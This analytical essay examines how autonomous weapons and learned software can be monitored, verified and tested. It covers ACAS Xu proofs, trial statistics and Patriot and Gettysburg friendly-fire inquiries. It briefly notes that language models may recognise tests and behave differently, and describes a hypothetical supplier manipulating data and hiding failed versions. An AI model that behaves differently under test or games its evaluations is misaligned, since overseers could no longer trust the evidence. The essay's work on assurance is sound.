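Monitors work well for rules about distance, altitude and load because instruments measure these quantities directly. The instruments can be wrong, but engineers usually know by roughly how much. If an altimeter may be off by 50 feet, they can raise the minimum altitude by 50 feet.

For the rule "do not hit a friend", two of the monitor's three steps are easy. It can predict where a shot will go, and its backup is simply to hold fire. The third step is hard because it needs a boundary between friend and enemy, which no instrument measures directly, and there is no equivalent of adding an extra 50 feet for safety. The monitor would have to rely on recognition software that estimates how likely the target is to be friendly. If that software uses machine learning, the monitor depends on the kind of program it was supposed to guard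 against. Holding fire whenever there is doubt would protect friends, but in battle it may also let an enemy shoot first.

Engineers can treat the rule about clear avenues of fire as a problem of geometry rather than identification, because software can calculate whether a known friendly aircraft is in the line of fire. But the rule protects only friendly aircraft whose positions the software knows.

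The X-62A flights showed that the AI agents could fly safely near another aircraft, but they could not test whether the agents could work out whose aircraft it was. In September 2023, the other jet was a known F-16 whose pilot was taking part in the test. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries.

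### Rules of engagement on a chip

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes extending hardware enforcement from flight limits to a commander's orders. Armed forces would write rules of engagement and mission plans as machine-readable clauses. Before each action, a component in the weapon would compare the action with the clauses and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named officer. A chip would enforce the decision even without a radio link. For some kinds of attack, several officers' separate systems would all have to agree.

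Blycha and colleagues use a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains as their worked example. The drone checks each manoeuvre against clauses stored on its chip and does not perform any that fall outside them. Its authority ends at limits set in the plan. Clauses about where and when a drone may fly should work for the same reason that altitude limits do. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

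Under the proposal, the weapon would identify friendly systems by checking their registered digital credentials before interacting with them. This is much better than guessing from a camera image, and commanders could revoke a credential if an enemy captured the equipment. But a friendly vehicle can lack a credential, like the army truck with the broken radio. The chip would also reject sensor data whose origin it could not verify. That would protect against forged images, but not against software that mislabels genuine ones.

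Like other locks, the chip can enforce a clause but can't supply the facts the clause depends on. If a clause requires an officer's approval, the proposed system would record who approved the attack and what data they relied on, which would help an inquiry even if the officer was wrong.

### The YFQ-44A missile shot and certification

The Air Force has made a similar choice for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that followed the X-62A work and will fly alongside crewed fighters. In July 2026 one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired a missile for the first time. The missile was inert and the target was digital, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). According to Anduril, quoted in Trevithick's *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026), its software took in a target track,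 an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired.

In its press release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promises that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same release, General Dale White says the drone can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters", but the release does not define those parameters. The two statements are compatible if the pilot chooses one target and the drone handles the launch, but they conflict if the parameters can describe a class of targets, such as any aircraft in a given area, because the drone would then choose among them.

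The test showed that the drone could carry out an operator's order to fire, but because the target was digital, it could not show whether the operator or the software would recognise a friendly aircraft. Human approval is easier to preserve for a long-range missile than in a close dogfight. Kendall had warned in 2023 that "if a human being is in the loop, you will lose", speaking of combat in which seconds count.

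Development has moved quickly since July. In October, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the Air Force had demonstrated control of the drone from an F-22 in flight. At the end of November, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reported the first missile launch by the programme's other drone, from General Atomics. The Air Force has ordered both types into production.

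Permission to fly a test aircraft with two safety pilots is different from certification of learned software for regular service. In April 2024, Valpiani said there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The Air Force's release on the YFQ-44A shot does not cover certification or whether the drone flies on learned or hand-written software. Testing alone is unlikely to provide the evidence needed for certification. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that traditional methods could require hundreds of billions of hours. The Department of Defense described the X-62A work as coming "in advance of formal verification methods", which would use mathematical proof instead of testing.

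## Proving that a neural network keeps a rule: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system

Test flights show how a learned program behaved in the situations it met, but a mathematical proof can cover every situation in a stated range. Researchers have proved that some neural networks keep certain rules. Neural networks are programs that turn input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple calculations, using settings found by training. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. It has no weapon, but like many rules for weapons, its rules forbid a certain output in a certain situation.

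### Forty-five small networks

ACAS Xu began as a large table that listed the best advice for each combination of sensor readings. The table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for a certified aircraft computer, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried to prove ten rules about an early prototype of these networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that wrong advice could be deadly, because it can steer an aircraft towards the one it is meant to avoid.

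Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It produces a score for each of five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height (nine values).

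Developers had earlier tested collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, whose inputs vary continuously, because a network might give good advice at 1,600 and 1,601 feet and bad advice somewhere in between.

One of the ten rules covers an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone. In that situation, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". As inequalities, the situation is

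1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

and the rule requires that, for every such input,

score(clear of conflict) > lowest of the other four scores

ρ is the distance in feet and θ is the intruder's direction in radians, so the intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead. ψ is the difference between the two aircraft's headings, and a value of about 3.14 would mean they are heading in exactly opposite directions. The speeds are in feet per second.

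### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, searches for an input that makes the network break the rule. If it finds one, the engineers have a specific failure to study. If it proves that none exists, the network keeps the rule for every input in the range.

The search is hard because of how the network calculates. Each of its 300 hidden nodes adds up numbers from the layer before, multiplied by weights, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This operation is called a ReLU:

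ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A node is active if its sum is positive and inactive if it is negative. Once the state of every node is known, the network reduces to linear formulas. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can check whether any input that produces those states breaks the rule. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

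Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by fixing a node's state only when it has to. A toy network with two nodes shows how. Its input d is a distance between 0 and 4, in thousands of feet:

a = max(0, d − 1)
b = max(0, d − 3)
score = a − 2b

Suppose the rule is that the score never exceeds 2. Since a can be as large as 3 and b as small as 0, a rough bound on the score is 3, which doesn't settle the matter. The program therefore splits the problem on node b:

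- If b is inactive, d is at most 3. Then a is at most 2, and so is the score.
- If b is active, d is at least 3, so a must be active too. The score is then (d − 1) − 2(d − 3) = 5 − d, which is at most 2.

The rule holds in both cases, and the program never had to split on a. If the limit had been 1.9, the search would have returned d = 3 as a counterexample, because the score there is 2.

Reluplex works in a similar way on the real networks. It first lets some nodes break the ReLU formula, then repairs them one at a time, splitting on a node only after repairing it repeatedly. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough for the bounds to determine how the rest behave, though this is not guaranteed. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

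### Results in 2017 and 2026

The table gives the results for five of the ten rules, with the total computing time where the search finished.

| Rule | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Intruder close, ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | proved for all | 8 hours |
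| Intruder far away: always "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Retraining changes the network's weights, so anything already proved about it has to be proved again.

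Under another rule, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. This rule failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which it was written. Katz and colleagues judged this failure acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. They may well be right, but their decision shows that engineers can respond to a counterexample by dropping the rule instead of fixing the network. With a weapon, somebody other than the manufacturer should probably make that decision.

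A network proved to keep the head-on rule could still let the aircraft collide if its earlier advice was bad. In the head-on case, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. The strongest turn the system can advise, 3 degrees per second, would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time.

To rule out collisions, researchers have to analyse the networks and the moving aircraft together, over a series of decisions. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) did this and found the prototype unsafe. This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, which were about single answers by single networks.

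Verification has since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest between 13 verification programs. One set of problems tested the ten ACAS Xu rules, with the first four applied to all 45 networks, for a total of 186. Three programs solved every problem in the set, including those Reluplex had failed to solve, within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Many of the problems took about two seconds.

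The largest network in the contest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters (the numbers set by training), compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 rules set for VGGNet16, but those rules were much more limited than the head-on rule.

The verification programs also make mistakes. The program in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The program in second place gave none, although its makers had written it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. Katz and colleagues said that Reluplex's results were not fully guaranteed because it used rounded arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require programs to supply a proof, which another program could check, whenever they report that a network keeps a rule.

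### Stable answers and right answers

The 18 rules for VGGNet16 all concern small changes to an image. Such a rule starts from one image x and requires that

label(x′) = label(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

This property, called local robustness, means that the answer is stable, though it may still be wrong. If a network labels a photograph of a friendly soldier "enemy", a robustness proof would guarantee that the network makes the same mistake on every nearly identical photograph.

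Researchers can get closer to proving correctness by starting only from images that people have labelled and that the network labels correctly. Ladner and colleagues report results for a classifier of small photographs that its developers had trained to make such proofs easier. It labelled 84 per cent of the test images correctly, and for 66 per cent the label was both correct and provably stable when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were about 57 and 35 per cent. Protection against larger changes therefore came with much lower accuracy, and even these proofs cover only images close to the test images.

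These neighbourhoods are tiny compared with how much a camera's view changes on a battlefield. One set of problems in the competition allowed an indoor robot's camera to move, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. An attacking drone's camera moves by metres, and the soldier in front of it may kneel, turn round or step behind a wall.

### Why "never fire on a friendly soldier" is out of reach

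It was possible to write the head-on rule for ACAS Xu because the network's inputs already had a meaning. Distance was one of the five inputs, so "close" could be defined as "between 1,500 and 1,800 feet". VGGNet16 receives about 150,000 numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. Nobody knows how to write inequalities over those numbers that include every picture of a friendly soldier and exclude everything else. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the same point about recognition tasks in general. Formal methods need a precise definition of the correct answer, and if we could give one, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore".

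Using a second network to identify which images show friendly soldiers would let the proof show only that the two networks' outputs agree. Both networks may make the same mistakes, especially if engineers trained them on the same photographs.

A better idea is to use a program that draws the images. In one problem set from the competition, this program is a neural network that takes a distance and four numbers controlling the surroundings, and draws a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Verification programs can treat the two as one network with five meaningful inputs, and check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance. The best programs proved 8 of the 21 rules in this set and found counterexamples to 12. An army could try the same with drawings of soldiers. The proof would cover only soldiers that the program can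 draw, so its value in a real battle would depend on whether the drawings include mud, smoke and damaged equipment.

The image may still not contain the answer, and no drawing program can solve that problem. Two soldiers in the same captured uniform can look identical but fight for different sides. A rule about pixels would have to treat them alike, so it would be wrong about one of them.

Language models are also hard to verify, because a rule such as "never recommend an attack on our own troops" would have to hold for every text the model might receive. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that checking all of them is infeasible even for modest lengths. GPT-2, a small model by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments, which allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten words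 or fragments. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied a method for certifying stable outputs to GPT-2, but the method succeeded on only some of the samples, and only for very small changes to the numbers that represent the text.

For a weapon, proof and runtime monitors therefore suit the same rules, those about quantities that instruments measure. Engineers could prove that a monitor keeps the firing circuit disconnected outside a given area if the position reading is correct. But they have to test whether the weapon recognises friendly soldiers inside that area.

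### What a run of clean trials can show

Suppose a weapon has the same probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a run of that length with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

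To show that a drone fires on friendly soldiers in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, engineers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 matters in a large war, because an army whose drones meet friendly soldiers 50,000 times could expect up to five attacks on them.

On their own, the X-62A's 21 flights without a violation support only the claim that the agents break a training rule on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights. A program that broke a rule on 5 per cent of flights would still have about a one in three chance of completing 21 without a violation.

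Calculation can replace some of these trials. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a rule. These bounds can be useful when a strict proof fails, because the network may break the rule in only a tiny part of the input range. However, someone has to specify how likely each kind of encounter is, and in war that depends partly on the enemy.

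### Updates, adapting enemies and unrepresentative tests

The calculation applies to one fixed program. Suppose a test range can run 40 realistic trials a day, and so needs about two years for 30,000. If the manufacturer updates the software every month, each version gets about 1,200 trials, which support a bound of only 0.25 per cent. Engineers can argue that a small update leaves most of the earlier evidence valid. That argument is often reasonable for a new radio driver but much less so for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change the network's behaviour in any situation. Engineers retrained the X-62A agents daily, and if a version flew only once, that flight supports a bound of 95 per cent, which is almost no evidence.

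Repeated testing can also mislead when people report only the successes. If a manufacturer tests 20 versions of a program, each just bad enough to have a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the manufacturer shows the army only the version that passed, the result looks like far stronger evidence than it is.

*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) examines this danger for systems that defend against drones. In one of its two hypothetical cases, an army buys a radar program that has to detect small drones with at least 85 per cent accuracy. The manufacturer has trained it only on data from clear skies and dry ground, and an employee has adjusted the data to reach the target. The army does not ask to see how the program was developed until after the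 purchase, and the manufacturer refuses, citing trade secrets. During an attack, a hailstorm makes the system trigger too early, and the base is destroyed. In the other case nobody cheats, but the developers have used only data from fixed-wing drones, so the system misses one with rotors.

Janssens and Middeldorp propose that manufacturers register their test designs in advance, along with every later update. This would have helped in both cases, because a buyer could have seen that the data contained no hail and no rotors. Registration would also make failed attempts harder to hide. But it can't reveal a danger that neither the manufacturer nor the buyer has thought of, and a buyer still has to insist on seeing the register before signing the contract.

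A more basic problem is that an enemy can adapt. A failure rate is an average over the situations tested, but an enemy can choose the situation. Suppose a drone mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones only when they carry one unusual pattern of reflected light, which occurs in 1 in 10,000 trials. If the enemy discovers this and projects the pattern onto every vehicle he sees, the drone will fail every time. A proof does not have this weakness, because it covers every input in its range, including the worst.

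Distribution shift can make the estimate wrong even when no enemy causes it. If a drone never fails in dry weather but fails in 2 per cent of encounters in snow, 30,000 trials in dry weather will produce no failures. In a campaign with snow a quarter of the time, the failure rate would be 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times the bound. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, point out that such shifts build up as a war goes on, for instance when armies change their uniforms. They argue that the 2024 version of the Geneva draft text put too much confidence in testing. Their white paper also concludes that nobody can reliably control autonomous weapons, but it supports this largely with invented scenarios. Their argument about changing conditions is much stronger because it applies to any program that learned from old data.

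Trials may also be less independent than they look. If a simulator runs each of 100 scenarios 300 times with trivial variations, the 30,000 results may contain little more information than 100 trials, which support a bound of 3 per cent. And the method assumes that the system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, which is doubtful for language models that can recognise a test.

### The best case for assurance

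Engineers can get much further by combining methods. Simulation is best for finding failures, because a computer can run millions of cases and search for the worst ones. Field trials can then show whether the simulator is accurate enough to rely on. For example, engineers could repeat 300 simulated encounters on a test range with inert weapons and compare the results. If the drone fails much more often on the range, its successes in simulation are weak evidence that it is reliable.

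The next stage could be real operations in which the software only proposes targets and a person decides whether to attack. If the software proposed attacking a friendly vehicle and the person noticed the mistake, the failure would be recorded and nobody would be harmed. This would give the army evidence from actual fighting, against an enemy trying to deceive the system, before it lets the weapon act alone.

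All this evidence is more relevant when the weapon's use is limited. For example, a military might allow a weapon to attack only large warships, in one area of open sea, for one hour after launch. Engineers can test such conditions far more thoroughly than street fighting, and a monitor can enforce the area and the time limit. Engineers can then prove that the monitor keeps the weapon within those limits and test how the weapon behaves there.

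Independent safeguards can also reduce the number of trials. Suppose a drone fires on a friendly vehicle only if its image recognition fails and a separate check of the vehicle's radio signal fails as well. About 300 clean trials of each safeguard would support a failure rate below 1 per cent for each. If the two fail independently, they fail together in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, so 600 trials do the work of 30,000. (The confidence is slightly lower, about 90 per cent, because both bounds have to be right.)

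This is the strongest argument that armies can show a weapon to be safe enough with a realistic amount of testing, but it depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. Smoke might blind the camera in the same battle where jamming blocks the radio. If that happens in 1 encounter in 200, and both safeguards then fail, the drone will fire on friendly vehicles at least 50 times as often as calculated. Engineers therefore have to test the safeguards together, under the conditions most likely to make both fail.

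## Air defences that fired on their own side

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system whose radar and software detect and classify objects in the sky. It had several safeguards against firing on friendly aircraft, but they all failed in both shootdowns.

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon system under the American definition. Hawley (2017) had worked on the system for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist. His *Patriot Wars* traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower down, where the sky is full of other aircraft and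 mistakes are far more likely.

There were early warnings in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, soldiers in Patriot units at first had no part in the decision to fire. The batteries began reacting to false targets on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack on the area, and units later switched to a manual mode. Hawley says the Army still trusted the automatic mode too much after the war. In 1992 he wrote a paper advising caution, without success.

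### How friendly aircraft identify themselves

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a battery or ship sends a radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used several IFF modes in parallel. Mode 1 was an unencrypted code that all of them carried, and Mode 4 was encrypted so that an enemy could not easily imitate it.

A correct reply to an identification signal is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly transponder may have lost power or the missile battery may lack the right codes. Suppose that a war involves 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles. If 1 per cent of the friendly flights had a silent transponder, 410 would fail to reply, more than 45 for every missile. The Patriot's software nevertheless counted a missing reply as one of the signs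 of a hostile missile. It also checked how the object flew, and had to rely on that to rule out nearly all of the friendly aircraft that did not reply.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq. Many training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix it properly.

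### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

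The software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its definition of such missiles was very broad. The programmers had based the definition on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path matched it as the aircraft began its descent. The British board thought the definition should have covered only the threat known to exist in Iraq.

The crew could check very little. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not respond to it, most likely because its transponder had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The airmen had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew about the fault.

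The crew could have waited, and the board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waits may die if the missile is real. US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

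In this case the software followed its rule. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The rule protected only aircraft that replied, so it did not protect a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, like the army truck with the broken radio.

### The F/A-18 and the F-16

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone readied the launchers. Engineers recommend this kind of safeguard, but it failed within two weeks.

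On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated it a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and decided that the missile was aimed at it and the unit it was defending. Each report made the others involved more confident that the jet was a missile. The Patriot missiles fired at the jet killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, had named avoiding the Patriots as one of his top concerns.

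The three matching reports probably shared a cause, which makes them weaker evidence than three independent reports would be. Hawley says there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference with the radar produced a false track. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests that two similar radars can create a "ghost" missile when they track the same aircraft in the same operating mode. If he is right, adding a second battery of the same type helped cause the false track that the battery then appeared to confirm.

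Accounts of the launch order differ. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Hawley reports that the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile and found White's jet. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

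CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, notes that an E-3 radar aircraft had tracked the two jets and reported them as friendly. The Patriot system classified them as unknown and did not connect its own track with the E-3's. The operator gave the order without examining the track, and the system fired a few seconds later. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because the available evidence would have justified stopping the missile in flight. Hawley considers that reasoning hindsight. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

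In a third incident, between these two, a pilot also mistook a friend for an enemy. He was flying an American F-16 and fired on a Patriot battery that he believed was an enemy missile site, according to the Defense Science Board. Press reports at the time said that the battery's radar had locked on to his jet. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) confirms that nobody was hurt.

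### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the campaign and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged. All nine engagements apparently succeeded, though the board called one only a probable success.

With so many friends in the sky, even a very accurate system produces a large share of false alarms. Suppose it detects every missile and mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one flight in 10,000. Then

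false alarms = 41,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 4
share of alarms that are false = 4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%

A system that is right about 99.99 per cent of friendly flights is therefore wrong in almost a third of its alarms. An operator who hears the first figure will naturally trust the system, but the second gives the chance that an alarm on the screen is false.

The real record was similar. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The other nine were against ballistic missiles. A Patriot fired once at something it had classified as an anti-radiation missile, and that classification was wrong.

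For only 1 per cent of its alarms to be false, the system could mistake a friend on no more than about one flight in 450,000. Testing could hardly establish such a rate, because by the rule of 3/n engineers would need about 1.35 million flights without an error, 33 times the number in the whole campaign. The task is harder still because many batteries may see the same flight. The board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft by some 60 Patriot units in the millions. With two million sightings, an error rate of one in a million would produce two false alarms on average.

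The calculation also suggests that crews can reduce friendly fire by treating alarms differently depending on how many friendly aircraft are nearby, and that planners can reduce it by having fewer friendly aircraft come near. The board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. The Tornado had followed the published route and height for its return, but whoever wrote those procedures had not accounted for the position of the Patriot batteries.

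The board wrote that a largely automatic protocol would suit heavy missile attacks, which the Patriot's designers had in mind. If an enemy fires 900 missiles during the same 41,000 flights, four false alarms are less than half a per cent of all alarms. Whether a crew should rely on automatic fire therefore depends partly on how many missiles the enemy fires, even if the crew and software stay the same.

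### USS Gettysburg and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's classification without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines how it is influenced by the user's experience and trust, the technical design, and the organisation. The organisation mattered most in the Patriot cases. The Army had trained the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to trust the system, so it would be unfair to call them gullible. Supervision is also tedious. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

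More than 20 years later, a US Navy captain made a similar mistake in deciding to fire. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles. One of the Gettysburg's missiles destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet.

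The ship's identification equipment had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening, and that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had repeated faults. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship's system labelled the jets "unknown". According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch had just come on duty and did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning.

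The investigators attributed the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. This is a less obvious form of automation bias. Even without a screen that said "enemy", the crew could make the error by assuming that a friend would have appeared as one. The officer who oversaw the battle gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

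TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage that night while a helicopter landed, and that the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar. Investigators found that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names this lack of joint training as a contributing cause.

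The investigators blamed the captain most. They found his decision neither reasonable nor prudent given all the information available to the ship, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy had already relieved the captain of command. But one of the IFF faults turned out to be a software problem across the fleet, TWZ reports, so replacing a captain would not have fixed it. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the ships' combat system.

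### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

On 2 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members survived. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites reports, based on people briefed on early findings, that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles. If those reports are right, a pilot made the mistake, and the incident is poor evidence about automated air defence.

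On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot survived. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts at least four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the conflict. Investigators have not published what the sensors displayed or how much of the decision was automated in either incident.

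### Lohatla and the drone boats

People often cite two other sets of accidents as cases of weapons firing on their own side, but they had different causes. In October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a computerised anti-aircraft gun swung round while firing and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports suggested a possible software fault. The South African defence minister later said that the military's inquiry had found a mechanical failure, a sheared pin, which suggests that the cause was not software misidentifying soldiers as targets. A physical stop on the gun's arc of fire might have saved them, but even a perfect identification system would not have.

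The US Navy had two accidents with drone boats in tests off California in 2025, according to Reuters. In one, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it and jumped over its deck. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. People familiar with the tests blamed software failures and human error. Like the fictional drone that killed its operator, the boat in the second accident endangered someone helping to run the test, but nothing suggests that it gained anything by doing so or had classified the captain at all.

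### Where the failures lay

The three shootdowns with published inquiries had faults at several points.

| Case | Rule | Sensing | Interface and communications | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | definition of a missile too broad; self-defence rules too loose | silent transponder, missing Mode 1 codes | no direct link to headquarters, no cockpit warning | to fire early and trust the system |
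| F/A-18, 2003 | safeguard depended on one command | false missile track | "ready" also meant "fire"; E-3's identification not matched | to trust the system |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | none published | IFF and Link 16 faults | new watch unaware of the faults | too little time with the carrier group |

Sensing failed in all three cases, and a stricter rule would not have stopped crews who believed they were firing at missiles. Some of the other faults were much easier to fix. A narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile might have saved the Tornado, though it would have risked missing an unusual weapon. A warning that "ready" would launch a missile might have saved White.

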